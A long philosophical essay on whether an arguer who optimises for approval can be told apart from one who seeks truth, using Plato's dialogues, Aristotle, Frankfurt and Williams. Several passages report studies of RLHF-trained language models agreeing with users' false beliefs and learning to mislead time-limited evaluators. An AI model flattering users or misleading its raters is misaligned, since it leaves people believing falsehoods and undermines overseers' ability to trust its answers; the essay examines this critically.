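# Persuasion without truth: whether an arguer who aims to convince can be told apart from one who aims at what is true

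## The question and the terms it needs

In the second half of the fifth century BCE, travelling teachers called sophists charged young men in Athens and other Greek cities for lessons in persuasive public speaking. Plato and Aristotle accused them of selling only the appearance of wisdom. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle defined the sophist as someone who makes money from "an apparent but unreal wisdom".

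The accusation may well be unfair to the sophists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), almost none of their own writings survive, and much of what we know about them comes from Plato, who was trying hard to show that Socrates was not one of them. But the accusation applies just as well to anyone whose reward depends on being convincing, such as a barrister, a salesman, a columnist, or a language model (a program that produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT) trained on people's ratings of its answers. Does that sort of reward produce an arguer who tracks the truth, and if it doesn't, could the audience tell?

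*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) explicitly brings the old charge against language models. It offers the interpretive conjecture that a model tuned by human approval practises the kind of persuasion that produces belief without knowledge. Whether this is right depends on several things that are easy to confuse.

### Two advisers

Two advisers, Ames and Burke, are helping a baker decide whether to open a second shop. Ames collects a fee when the baker accepts his recommendation. Burke wants her to be right about the shop and gains nothing from her agreement. They know the trade equally well and have read the same accounts.

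Most of the time the two men will give the same advice for the same reasons, and a listener couldn't tell them apart. If the baker's first shop is losing money and she knows it, "don't expand" is true and also easy to persuade her of, and the easiest way to persuade her is to point to the accounts. Ames has no reason to say anything false here, because she would notice and he would lose the fee.

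Now suppose that the first shop is thriving, that the baker badly wants to open a second, and that the lease on the new premises lets the landlord raise the rent steeply after a year. She is not going to read the lease. The evidence points to no, but the answer she would like best is yes. Ames tells her yes, and Burke tells her no. This is a *divergence case*, in which the best-received answer is not the true one, so the two arguers would say different things.

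Ames can get his fee without lying. He can say only that the street is busy and the first shop is doing well, both of which are true. Burke can put the bad news as kindly and clearly as he likes, but he won't change the answer. A divergence can also be about confidence. Sometimes nobody can tell how the shop will do, but clients tend to prefer an adviser who sounds sure.

Whether a case is a divergence case depends on the audience as well as the subject. If the baker had a sister who was a property lawyer and would read the lease, Ames would recommend against the shop too, because recommending it would lose him the fee. The number of divergence cases therefore depends on what the audience wants to hear, what it can check, and how soon it finds out that it was wrong.

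The same problem arises with language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study cases where a user's message reveals a false belief and the model can either endorse or correct it. If the people rating the answers like being agreed with, they will rate the endorsement higher even though the correction is true. The study counts as sycophancy only agreement with a false belief the user has signalled, and leaves out mistakes the model would have made anyway. The same caution applies to Ames, who might recommend the shop because he misread the lease.

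### Three separate questions

With the two advisers in view, the general question breaks into three:

1. Are the two aims distinct, or does wanting to convince come to the same thing as wanting to be right?
2. Can an arguer convince people reliably without knowing the truth?
3. Can an observer who sees only the arguments, and how people received them, tell which arguer is speaking?

Even if Ames and Burke want different things, Ames may not be able to get by without knowing the business. Suppose the baker runs every recommendation past a competent lawyer and a competent accountant. The advisers' aims still differ, but Ames can now convince her and earn his fee only by finding out what is true. And even if bluffing does work on her, an attentive observer won't necessarily see through him. An observer with a long record of Ames's advice might find him out, perhaps because he never says that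 he doesn't know, but might not if Burke is also a confident man. If an observer can tell the advisers apart by their aims, the aims must differ, but failure to tell them apart is no evidence that the aims are the same.

Someone could deny that the two aims are distinct. Protagoras, the most prominent of the sophists, wrote that man is the measure of all things, and on one ancient reading he meant that whatever seems true to a person is true for that person. If so, whatever an adviser convinces the baker of is true for her, and divergence cases cannot arise. But her rent will go up whatever she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a similar difficulty in the view as Plato presents it. Protagoras also says that an expert speaker can persuade a city to adopt better judgements, which seems to require facts about what is better for the city that don't depend on how things seem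 to it now.

The history of the sophists also suggests that an observer will find the two kinds of arguer hard to tell apart. In 423 BCE the comic playwright Aristophanes put Socrates on stage as a sophist, and the joke would not have worked if Athenians had found the difference obvious. Scholars have since looked for the difference in method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* reviews these attempts and finds them unconvincing. Henry Sidgwick proposed that Socrates asked questions while the sophists gave display speeches. But Gorgias and Protagoras both claimed skill at short exchanges, and Socrates gives long speeches in Plato's dialogues and reasons fallaciously in many of them. Alexander Nehamas concluded that Socrates differed from the sophists in overall purpose and not in method. Aristotle had similarly said that people who argue to win and people who argue for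 a reputation they can turn into money use the same arguments with different motives.

If that is right, an observer who has only the arguments to go on can learn about the advisers' aims only from their disagreements. He can learn a lot from those, but only if he knows which adviser is right, and the audience hired an adviser because it didn't know. The observer can wait for the outcome, pool a large number of cases, or ask questions he can already answer and hope that Ames doesn't recognise the test. It isn't obvious in advance that any of these methods works, because a skilled enough Ames will try to convince the observer as well as the audience.

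### Terms

*Reception* is an audience's response to an argument, which may be belief, approval, a vote, a rating or a purchase. One response can occur without another, as when people praise advice they don't intend to follow, and rewards usually depend on whichever response is easiest to record.

A *reception-optimiser* is an arguer, human or machine, who chooses what to say by how people will receive it. A *truth-seeker* chooses by what the evidence supports, even when people will receive it less well. Both definitions concern what governs the choice, so we can apply them to a machine without deciding whether it wants things. Most real arguers are a mixture of the two. A truth-seeker can still be wrong, because evidence can mislead. A reception-optimiser may say nothing false for long periods, and differs from a liar, who needs a view about what is true in order to steer people away from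 it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses the word "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for its truth.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of how anyone received the argument. For a computer program, it might be whether the program passes a thorough set of tests. For the baker, it is roughly how the accounts look in two years, which is late to find out whether the argument was right.

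*Apparent reasoning quality* is how good a piece of reasoning seems to the people judging it. *Real reasoning quality* depends on whether the premises are true or well supported and whether the conclusion follows from them. Aristotle gives an example of reasoning that seems good but is bad: rain makes the ground wet, the ground is wet, so it has been raining. Most people accept this, but the ground may be wet because somebody washed the street. Reasoning can also seem bad but be good. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "This test is seldom wrong, and yours came back positive. But among people like you, the disease is far rarer than the test's false alarms, so you probably don't have it." This sounds like wishful thinking, but if the disease really is that much rarer than the false alarms, the doctor's conclusion is right to draw because most of the people who test positive are healthy.

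Bad reasoning can reach a true conclusion, so checking the answer against ground truth doesn't check the reasoning. How good an argument appears also depends on who is judging it. Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee good judgment. Aristotle remarked that experts often lose arguments to people who know nothing of their science, because the experts fail to draw the distinction that would expose the fallacy.

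Judges can also be machines. *Challenging the Evaluator (2025)* tested how language models respond to users' rebuttals. Rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded the models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Successful rebuttals also scored higher on average for the quality of their reasoning, so both amount and quality seem to have mattered.

### How a language model learns from approval

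Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*, trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a program predicting their ratings, score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions and answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. Next they show people alternative answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers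 usually limit how far this step changes the model, because the score is "at best a proxy" for what they want, and optimizing hard enough for a proxy produces bad answers that score well.

Nobody in that process has to know the right answer. Lambert points out that the answer people choose is often not correct, only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that sometimes all of them are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: whether the output is correct, how people with limited time rate it, and the score used in training as a stand-in for those ratings. In the terms above, these are ground truth, reception and the output of the reward model. Training directly optimizes the score, so researchers have to measure whether people's ratings and correctness rise with it.

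In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Answers with high scores gain probability at the expense of the rest. When training pushes only lightly toward high scores, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common on a given prompt if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and less common if they score lower. When training pushes harder, the averages no longer reliably predict the change, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh all the others.

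Developers now train these systems with verifiable rewards as well as RLHF. An automatic check decides whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right, so the reward depends on correctness to the extent that the check is reliable. A current language model is therefore not a pure reception-optimiser. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify, though a preference for answers that agree with the reader may be one of those tastes.

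### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can settle whether the two aims are distinct, because one coherent case in which they recommend different answers is enough to show that they are. It can't show how often such cases come up, or whether Ames would get away with it.

In a formal model, the modeller states assumptions about what the arguer and the audience know and want, then works out what follows. For example, the result about agreeing and correcting answers is that if agreement scores higher on average, light training pressure will increase it. The algebra can't show whether real raters reward agreement, so someone has to check the ratings.

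Experimenters can measure how often people accept a wrong answer when someone argues for it well, provided the correct answer is known and the judges don't have access to it. Wen and colleagues used questions about long passages, for which readers without a time limit had already established the correct answers, and gave their own evaluators three minutes each. The design is sensible, but the resulting rates apply only to those evaluators, that task and that time limit. Because the answers must be known in advance, experimenters also can't test the questions on which people most need advice, which are the ones nobody can answer, and I don't see a way around this.

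Records from outside the laboratory, such as those from courtrooms, markets, elections and deployed AI systems, show how arguers behave when money and careers are at stake and they have had years to practise. But nobody assigned their incentives at random, and we often learn late or never whether their claims were true. Such a record may show clearly that people who earned their living by convincing others said many false things, but not whether they would have said them anyway.

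## Plato and Aristotle on persuading without knowledge

In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates asks Gorgias, a teacher of public speaking, what he teaches. Gorgias replies that he teaches people to persuade juries, councils and assemblies. Socrates points out that a teacher of arithmetic also persuades his pupils, and asks whether learning something is the same as coming to believe it (454c–455a). Gorgias says the two differ, since belief can be false but knowledge can't. He concedes that an orator in court gives the jury only belief. Socrates adds that nobody could teach so large a jury about such important matters in so short a time.

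So far the argument concerns only the listeners. Even Burke, the adviser who wants the baker to be right, would leave her with mere belief if she gave him only one minute to speak. Plato still has to show that a speaker can persuade without knowledge, and Gorgias's boasts help him show it.

### The doctor and the orator

Gorgias says that he often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to take medicine or submit to surgery when his brother couldn't (456b). He then claims that an orator competing with a doctor before an assembly for the post of public physician would get it if he wanted it.

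At the bedside, the brother had already chosen the treatment, so if he was a good doctor, the patient ended up believing something true. In the assembly, however, no one who knows medicine has vouched for what the orator tells people.

Socrates questions Gorgias about the assembly (459a–c). Gorgias agrees that the orator would be more persuasive than the doctor only in front of a crowd, that a crowd here means people who don't know medicine, and that the orator doesn't know medicine either. Socrates concludes that when the audience doesn't know the subject, a speaker who doesn't know it either will be more convincing than one who does. The orator therefore doesn't need to learn the facts, only how to seem to know them.

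The audience's ignorance is a premise of this argument, since Gorgias grants that the orator would lose among people who know medicine. The orator's victory is also a premise, and Gorgias's claim is our only evidence for it. Socrates had already given a reason to doubt it when he said that a city appointing doctors or shipbuilders looks for the most skilful (455b). Voters who know no medicine can still ask whose patients recovered. Gorgias answered that Athens built its harbours and walls on the advice of the politicians Themistocles and Pericles, not of its builders. But whether to build a wall is largely a question of policy, on which a builder has no special knowledge, so the example doesn't show an orator beating an expert on the expert's own subject. Plato has shown only that if the listeners can't judge the matter themselves and have no other way to check, the doctor's knowledge gives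 him no advantage that they can see.

### Cookery and medicine

Polus, a younger admirer of Gorgias, then asks Socrates what he thinks rhetoric is. Socrates calls it a knack for producing pleasure and a branch of flattery (462c–463b). Gymnastics and medicine look after the body, and legislation and justice look after the soul. A form of flattery imitates each of these: cosmetics imitates gymnastics, cookery imitates medicine, sophistry imitates legislation, and rhetoric imitates justice. The cook pretends to know which foods are best for the body. If a cook and a doctor competed before a jury of boys, the doctor would starve to death (464d). Later, Socrates predicts that his own trial would be like that of a doctor accused by a cook before children (521e).

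Plato makes two complaints about flattery here (465a). It aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best, and it can't explain the nature of the things it uses, so it doesn't know why they work. Someone can have either fault without the other. A cook who had studied nutrition could explain what sugar does to the boys and still serve them pudding, and an ignorant parent might want what is best for them and still feed them badly. The complaint about aims therefore applies to any reception-optimiser, however much he knows, while the complaint about ignorance applies to many well-meaning people.

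The analogy is weaker for the soul than for the body. Boys who live on pudding will eventually feel ill, and most people will agree that they are. But if an orator persuades a jury to convict the wrong man, the jurors may go home content and never learn of their mistake. Plato recognized this problem. In the *Phaedrus* (263a–b), Socrates observes that everyone means the same thing by "iron" or "silver" but that people disagree about "just" and "good", and that rhetoric has most power where they disagree.

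### What the sophists said for themselves

In Plato's dialogue, Gorgias defends rhetoric as a neutral skill (456c–457c). He argues that if a trained boxer beats up his father, we blame the boxer and don't expel his trainer from the city. This answers the charge that rhetoric is wicked, but Gorgias concedes that an orator can use the skill on either side of a question.

The historical Gorgias went further in his *Encomium of Helen*, which defends Helen of Troy against the blame for leaving her husband. He argues, in part, that if a speech persuaded her, she was as helpless as if someone had used force. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that people rely on opinion because they don't know the past, present and future, and that speech acts on the soul as drugs act on the body. Some speeches cause grief, others cause courage, and some bewitch. Here too the audience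 is ignorant, and Gorgias treats its ignorance as the normal human condition.

It is unclear how seriously Gorgias meant this. On the usual translation, he says that everyone who persuades does so by composing a false speech, but the classicist D. M. MacDowell took the Greek to say only that many people have done so. The milder reading fits better with the opening, where Gorgias calls truth the ornament of speech. At the end, he calls the whole piece a plaything.

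In his *Defence of Palamedes*, speech is much weaker. Palamedes is a Greek hero at Troy whom Odysseus has framed for treason. He argues that he could not have betrayed the Greeks even if he had wanted to, and would not have wanted to even if he could. But he tells his judges that the verdict would be easy if words could make the truth about events plain to listeners. Since they can't, he says, the judges should take their time. In the legend the Greeks put him to death. Helen's seducer didn't need the truth to succeed, while Palamedes fears that the truth and a good speech won't be enough. The two speeches differ on how strong words are, but in both, a true claim has no special power over people who don't already know that it is true.

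Isocrates, a rival of Plato's who ran his own school in Athens, gave the most serious defence. He called what he taught philosophy and denied that belief without knowledge was a defect in practical matters. *The Sophist's Puzzling Episteme in the Sophist* cites his *Against the Sophists* (17), where oratory is the work of a brave soul that can form judgements, and judgements are the best anyone can reach about what to do. In the *Antidosis* (271) he calls a man wise if his opinions usually hit on the best course. He is surely right that nobody can know how the baker's second shop will do, but the accounts and the lease still support one judgement better than another. Ames and Burke can therefore be told apart even where neither has knowledge in Plato's demanding sense.

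Isocrates also argued that a speaker who wants to persuade will take care of his character, because people believe men of good repute (*Antidosis* 278). That gives Ames a reason to be honest only if the baker and her friends can find out when he isn't, since otherwise he needs only a good reputation.

### Must a deceiver know the truth?

In the *Gorgias*, Plato treats ignorance as no obstacle to an orator's success, but in the later *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates argues that it is one. Plato describes rhetoric in the *Phaedrus* as an art of leading the soul by means of words, in private conversation as well as in court (261a). Phaedrus has heard that an orator needs to know only what will seem just to the people judging, because persuasion comes from what seems true (259e–260a).

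Socrates first asks Phaedrus to suppose that neither of them knows what a horse is, but that Socrates knows Phaedrus thinks it is the tame animal with the longest ears. Socrates could then persuade Phaedrus to buy a donkey by praising it as a mount for battle. Plato compares this to an orator who persuades an ignorant city to do evil by praising it as good (260b–d). Both cases show that ignorant persuasion does harm, but they don't show that it fails, because the harm happens only if the listener is persuaded.

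Socrates therefore needs an argument that ignorance makes a speaker worse at persuading, and he offers one at 261e–262c:

1. People are more easily deceived about things that differ a little than about things that differ a lot.
2. A speaker who moves by small steps is more likely to reach the opposite of where he began without anyone noticing.
3. So a speaker who is to deceive others, and not be deceived himself, must know exactly how things resemble and differ from one another.
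4. Nobody who is ignorant of the truth about a thing can tell how closely other things resemble it.
5. People who come to believe what is false do so through certain resemblances.
6. So nobody who doesn't know what each thing really is can be an expert at leading people by resemblances to the opposite view, or at escaping when others try it on him.

Socrates concludes that a speaker who has chased opinions without knowing the truth has only a ridiculous sort of art.

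Moore (2013), in *Deception and Knowledge in the Phaedrus*, argues that the reasoning breaks down at step 3. Step 2 concerns moves that seem small to the audience, but step 3 concerns resemblances between things as they really are. The argument doesn't connect the two, and Phaedrus doesn't notice the change because "resemblance" covers both. Moore distinguishes *audience knowledge* (what the listeners believe) from *objective knowledge* (how things are). Deceiving someone takes only audience knowledge. Ames can lead the baker from "the street is busy" to "the shop will pay" if he knows that she treats these as nearly the same thing. Knowing whether busy streets do make shops pay helps him only if she is going to check.

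Moore thinks avoiding deception takes even less, because a listener can refuse to listen or to agree. But refusing to agree with anybody would protect the baker from Ames and also stop her from learning from Burke, and she hired an adviser because she needed to believe something about the shop. To learn from people safely, she would need some way to tell good steps from bad.

On Moore's reading, Socrates misleads Phaedrus by the same method he is describing. He leads him from the view that orators need only opinions to the view that they need the truth, by small steps that each sound like the last. To do this, Socrates needs to know only what Phaedrus will accept. Moore thinks Plato intended this. He notes that Socrates has personified "arguments" make the case and tells them to persuade Phaedrus, shortly after Phaedrus has said that persuasion depends on what seems true. Moore may be right,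 but Socrates never tells Phaedrus that he has fooled him, and the dialogue later relies on the conclusion. The argument has a gap at step 3 whether or not Plato noticed it.

A defender of Plato can retreat to a weaker claim. Step 6 concerns an expert who can always succeed, which must include succeeding against opponents, and Socrates has just said that the same art exposes the resemblances other speakers have disguised (261e). If the baker's sister, the property lawyer, is in the room, Ames has to know what is in the lease to predict her objections. Moore accepts that knowledge is useful with experts and for a long career, since people with a bad record don't get hired, but he points out that Plato claimed it was necessary. He adds that even with experts, a speaker learns how to persuade a geometer by working through the geometry as she would, which shows him what she is likely to accept,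 rather than from the truth of the theorem.

The dialogue also contains the sophists' reply. Plato has Socrates say that Gorgias and Tisias, an early teacher of rhetoric, ranked probabilities above truths (267a), and later has him present their case (272d–273c). They say that people in court care only about what is convincing, not about the truth. Suppose a weak but brave man beats up a strong coward and takes his cloak. The truth would help neither man in court, because it is unlikely. The coward should claim there were several attackers instead of admitting that one weak man beat him. The weak man should prove that they were alone and ask how someone so weak could have attacked someone so strong.

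Socrates answers that people accept the probable because it resembles the truth, and that whoever knows the truth is best at finding resemblances (273d). This answer is weaker than it seems, because the small man's argument doesn't require him to know what happened on the night. He needs to know only that small men seldom attack large ones, or at least that jurors think so. He was there, but an advocate who had no idea what happened could make the same speech for him just as well.

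How much truth a persuader needs therefore depends on how much his audience can check, from almost none for an orator before the assembly to a great deal for an arguer whose every step must get past a competent critic. This reconciles the two dialogues fairly well.

### Knowing the truth and caring about it

Even if the argument in the *Phaedrus* were sound, it would show that a skilled deceiver knows the truth, but he would still be a deceiver. Just after reaching his conclusion, Socrates himself remarks that the speeches under discussion show how someone who knows the truth can mislead his hearers with playful words (262d). Knowledge also makes lying more reliable. In the *Hippias Minor* (366e–367a), Socrates argues that the man who knows arithmetic is the best liar about sums, since an ignorant liar might give the right answer by accident.

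Plato needs another premise to get from knowledge to good intentions, and he supplies one in the *Gorgias* (460b–c). A man who has learned building is a builder, and a man who has learned music is a musician, so a man who has learned what is just is just, and will never want to act unjustly. Gorgias accepts this, contradicting his earlier remarks about pupils who misuse their training. He shouldn't have accepted it. Learning to build makes someone able to build but doesn't make him want to. A person can likewise know which verdict is just and argue for the other one because it pays better. In the *Phaedrus* (273e), Socrates says that a sensible man takes such trouble over speaking in order to please the gods and not his fellow men. This is a claim about what the speaker should aim at, and nothing in the argument about resemblances supports it. A further question, which later experimenters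 have tested on language models, is whether a persuader even keeps his knowledge when nobody rewards him for it.

### The maker of appearances

Plato tries again to define the sophist in the *Sophist*, where a visitor from Elea questions a young mathematician, Theaetetus. The visitor starts from the sophist's claim that he can argue about everything and teach others to do the same (232b–e). Nobody can know everything, so the sophist's apparent wisdom must come from something else. A painter can show small children a picture from a distance and make them think he can produce the real thing, and a sophist can do this to young people with words (234b–c). Many of them change their minds as they grow older and run into the facts. Plato concludes that the sophist is a juggler and "an imitator of realities" (235a, trans. Fowler 1921).

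The visitor then distinguishes two ways of making images (235d–236c). One copies the true proportions of the original, and the other changes them to suit the viewer. The sculptor of a colossal statue, for example, makes the upper parts larger than they should be, because they would otherwise look too small from the ground. Someone who could see the statue properly would find that it doesn't look like a beautiful body at all. A speaker who fits a speech to its reception likewise adjusts it to the audience's point of view. The comparison is awkward for Plato in one respect, because a sculptor who distorts proportions successfully has probably studied the real ones, so making appearances doesn't by itself imply ignorance.

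Plato introduces ignorance in the last series of divisions (267a–268d). He separates people who make appearances with tools from people who use their own voice and body. Some of the latter know the thing they imitate and some don't, as when a man with only a vague opinion about justice tries hard to seem just. Some of the ignorant imitators sincerely think they know, while others have spent so long in argument that they suspect they are ignorant of what they pretend to know. Among those who suspect their own ignorance, a man who makes long speeches to crowds is a popular orator, and one who works in private, with short questions that force people to contradict themselves, is a sophist.

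This description also comes close to fitting Socrates, who questioned people in private until they contradicted themselves and suspected that he knew nothing. The important difference is that he admitted it. Earlier in the dialogue, the visitor describes teachers who cure people of thinking they know what they don't. He hesitates to call them sophists, comparing the resemblance to that between a wolf and a dog, but settles on "noble sophistry" (230b–231b). In *Plato on the Rhetoric of Philosophers and Sophists*, McCoy, like Nehamas, finds no method that separates philosophers from sophists. Plato's Socrates uses arguments from probability, cross-examination, myths and appeals to shame, as the rhetoricians did. McCoy locates the difference in the philosopher's character and in what he loves, which is hard to judge from his words. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles calls Socrates a demagogue, and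 in the *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that Socrates refutes people because he loves honour. Plato invented these exchanges, so they are weak evidence of what real sophists thought of Socrates, but they show that Plato expected intelligent listeners to misjudge him.

### Aristotle: equal ability and different choice

Aristotle explained more exactly how bad arguments pass for good ones. He wrote in *On Sophistical Refutations* (165a) that we can't bring the things we discuss into the conversation, so we use words in their place, as people use pebbles for counting. But there are more things than words, so one word has to stand for several. People who don't know how words work are then as easy to cheat as people who are clumsy with the pebbles. The argument in the *Phaedrus* is a good example, if Moore is right about "resemblance". Aristotle's remedy is knowledge, because someone who knows a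 subject should avoid false arguments in it and be able to expose anyone who uses them.

Aristotle was more hopeful than Plato about audiences. In the *Rhetoric* (1355a) he holds that what is true and just is naturally stronger than its opposite, that people have a fair natural capacity for truth and usually reach it, and that the true side is generally easier to prove. The *truth advantage* is the extent to which a true claim is easier to argue for successfully than a false one, other things equal, and Aristotle believed it was real. When a jury goes wrong, he blames the speakers who had the better case and argued it badly. He thinks the doctor who loses to the orator should study rhetoric. He admits that even the most exact knowledge won't persuade some audiences, and that a speaker must then argue from opinions those audiences already share.

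Aristotle's claim is hard to test by looking at particular trials, because he can blame every defeat of the truth on a poor speaker. A fair test needs equally able speakers on both sides and a question whose answer somebody knows. Later experiments have tried to arrange this. If truth's advantage is large, it also changes what a reception-optimiser will do. Ames, who is free to choose his side, will choose the true one more often because it is easier to argue convincingly. A hired advocate can't choose his side, so the advantage only makes him lose more often when his client is in the wrong. In a divergence case, however, the false answer is easier to argue convincingly.

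A few lines later (1355b), Aristotle distinguishes the two arguers by saying that what makes a man a sophist is "not his faculty, but his moral purpose" (in the translation that McCoy quotes). His reason is that someone trained in argument has to recognise apparent proofs as well as real ones, or he couldn't expose the apparent ones. Anyone who can spot a fallacy can also use it. Aristotle even recommends learning to argue both sides of a question, though he says that we shouldn't persuade people of what is wrong.

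The ability Aristotle describes in the *Rhetoric* is skill in argument, which a person can have with or without knowledge of medicine or leases. This need not conflict with his other account, on which the sophist has only apparent wisdom. But a man could have both the skill and the knowledge and still choose as a sophist chooses. He and the honest arguer would then be equally able and differ only in aim, as Ames and Burke do. A doctor could easily expose Plato's ignorant orator by asking him about medicine, but Aristotle's sophist might do as well as Burke when examined on both the subject and logic.

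Kolb (1990), in *Postmodern Sophistications*, objects that separating persuasion from rational argument by purpose begs the question. Both speakers want the listener to agree, and describing one of them as seeking rational agreement assumes the difference in dispute. Kolb is right that wanting agreement doesn't separate them, but we can describe the difference without calling either man rational, because Ames and Burke give different advice in divergence cases. Kolb also argues that Plato exaggerated the danger, because opinions resist attempts to change them. This limits what a sophist can do, but it won't protect the baker, who already wants to open the shop.

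Aristotle says little about what the choice is. He mentions money and reputation, but a doctor who takes fees may still tell patients what they don't want to hear, and an unpaid speaker may care only about applause. A fee gives Ames a motive to care most about how an argument is received, but Burke could take the same fee and keep to the evidence.

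## Modern accounts of what it is to care about truth

Aristotle left this choice largely undescribed, and much of the modern discussion of it starts from an essay about people who don't care whether they are right.

### The liar and the bullshitter

In *On bullshit*, Frankfurt (1988) argues that a liar must pay close attention to the truth. He must think he knows what is true in order to choose something he believes is false, and for the lie to work, he must fit it among the true things his listener already believes. The bullshitter picks or invents whatever suits his purpose, and considers the facts only when they affect his chances of getting away with it. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers. The orator cares little what the crowd believes about American history, as long as it thinks he is a patriot.

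On Frankfurt's account, the bullshitter always hides how little he cares whether his statements are true. The statements may still be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing, defective only in how it was made. If he is right, nobody can identify bullshit by inspecting a single statement.

Ames, the adviser who collects a fee when the baker accepts his recommendation, can be a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter in Frankfurt's terms. When the first shop is losing money, he tells the truth. If the baker asks whether the rent on the new premises can go up, and Ames has read the lease and is sure that she won't read it, he lies. If she asks what the neighbourhood will be like in five years, he bullshits by giving a confident forecast when he has no idea. His aim is the same each time, but the answer that will be best received changes.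 Frankfurt first wrote as if nobody could lie and bullshit at once. In a passage quoted in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025), he later accepted that an advertiser who doesn't care what the truth is, but happens to know it, does both. Ames's answer about the rent is probably also both a lie and bullshit.

Someone who chooses arguments for their effect on an audience needn't be a bullshitter, though, because Frankfurt requires some deception about what the speaker is trying to do. A barrister chooses her arguments by how the jury will respond to them, but everyone in court knows that this is her job.

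Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a habitual bullshitter may stop paying attention to how things are. He offers no evidence for this psychological claim. He is more persuasive when he says that people bullshit whenever circumstances make them talk about more than they know. An adviser who can't charge for saying "I don't know" is often in that position.

### Honest nonsense and careful evasion

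Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt described only one kind of bullshit. The kind that bothered Cohen appears in academic writing, and its fault lies in the text, whatever the writer's state of mind. A passage is bullshit in his sense if nobody can make it clear, because any clear version would be a different claim. An honest reader can believe such a passage and repeat it. Cohen gives a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar as an example, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

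Cohen borrows a test from a colleague, Arthur Brown, which is to add a "not" to a sentence or take one away. If the sentence seems just as plausible afterwards, the reader hasn't grasped any claim in it. But the result depends on the reader. Someone who knows no physics will find "the proton is lighter than the neutron" about as plausible with a "not" as without, though the sentence is clear and true. The test also doesn't catch Ames, since "the street is busy" is clear. Cohen doesn't claim that it catches all bullshit. He also applies the term to arguments that are grossly deficient in logic or evidence, and to speculation that nobody could ever check.

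He recommends criticising the product rather than the process, because we can see only the product. That is good advice for a reviewer with the whole argument in front of him, but it is less useful to the baker, who has to decide whether to believe Ames about a lease she hasn't read. She can't inspect that product, so she has to ask what sort of process it came from.

The philosopher Thomas Carson objects that a bullshitter may care a lot about truth. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, quotes one of his examples. A politician opposes abortion but wants the votes of people who support abortion rights. She has to say whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that made abortion a constitutional right. She replies that many factors matter, that the Court is a venerable institution, and that she would look for an outstanding legal mind.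 She avoids saying anything false because she doesn't want to be caught out on television. Cova adds the examples of a restaurant menu that gives fish and potatoes a grand name and a CV that makes two months of typing survey results into a spreadsheet sound like running a department. Their writers also make sure that what they write is in some sense true.

In an earlier paper, Stokke and Fallis tried to repair Frankfurt's account so that it covered Carson's cases. They proposed that a bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says answers the question under discussion, either truly or falsely, judged by her evidence. This covers the politician, who would prefer not to answer at all. Cova replies that it misses the menu-writer, who answers the question of what is for dinner and has probably checked with the chef.

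"Bullshit" may not name a single thing, but Carson's example also shows that speakers can care whether their own words are true and be completely indifferent to whether their listeners end up believing something true. The politician cares whether her sentences are true but not whether the voters learn the answer. Ames does the same when he talks about the busy street and leaves out the rent. His indifference matters because the baker's decision about the lease will depend on what the baker believes.

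### Accuracy and sincerity

Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), divided truthfulness into two virtues. *Accuracy* is taking the trouble to get one's beliefs right, which includes resisting wishful thinking. *Sincerity* is making what one says reflect what one believes. Williams thought sincerity required more than avoiding false statements. In one of his examples, a woman tells a man that someone has been opening his mail. This is true, but she opened it herself, and she expects him to assume otherwise.

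An arguer can have one virtue without the other. Ames would be accurate but insincere if he read every page of the lease, worked out the rent to the penny, and kept quiet about what he found. Burke might like the baker so much that he only glances at the accounts before telling her that the second shop will thrive. He would be sincere but careless, and she would still lose her money.

Some philosophers want to call Burke's carelessness bullshit too. According to Cova, Moberger says this of sincere believers in astrology, who want to speak truly but don't check enough to do so. Cova finds the proposal too broad. A man who trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears might hear in one that homeopathy doesn't work, and in a worse one that it cures cancer. He has checked equally little in both cases, yet it seems odd to call the true claim bullshit. Cova may be right about the word,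 but the man was right only by luck, and he showed the same lack of accuracy, in Williams's sense, both times.

Sincerity is also a poor substitute for accuracy. Frankfurt describes people who stop believing they can get the facts right and try instead to be true to themselves. He thinks this is a mistake, because facts about ourselves are no easier to know than other facts and may well be harder.

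### Changing the facts

We can try to make "caring about the truth" testable by asking whether the arguer would have said something else if the facts had been different and the audience the same. Suppose the lease had capped the rent, so that the second shop was a good bet. Burke, on a careful day, would have told the baker to go ahead instead of warning her off. Ames would have told her to go ahead in either case, so his advice doesn't depend on the lease.

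Passing this test is weaker evidence of caring about truth than failing it is of indifference. If the baker's sister, the property lawyer, is going to read the lease, Ames's advice will change with its contents just as Burke's does. Cova similarly describes a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize more than the truth. He knows that his theories must be true to win it, so he checks his evidence carefully and revises his theories when they don't fit it. Cova rightly says that it would be strange to call him a bullshitter. But his passing the test shows only that something makes his claims depend on the facts, which might be his own concern for truth or the colleagues who will try to repeat his experiments.

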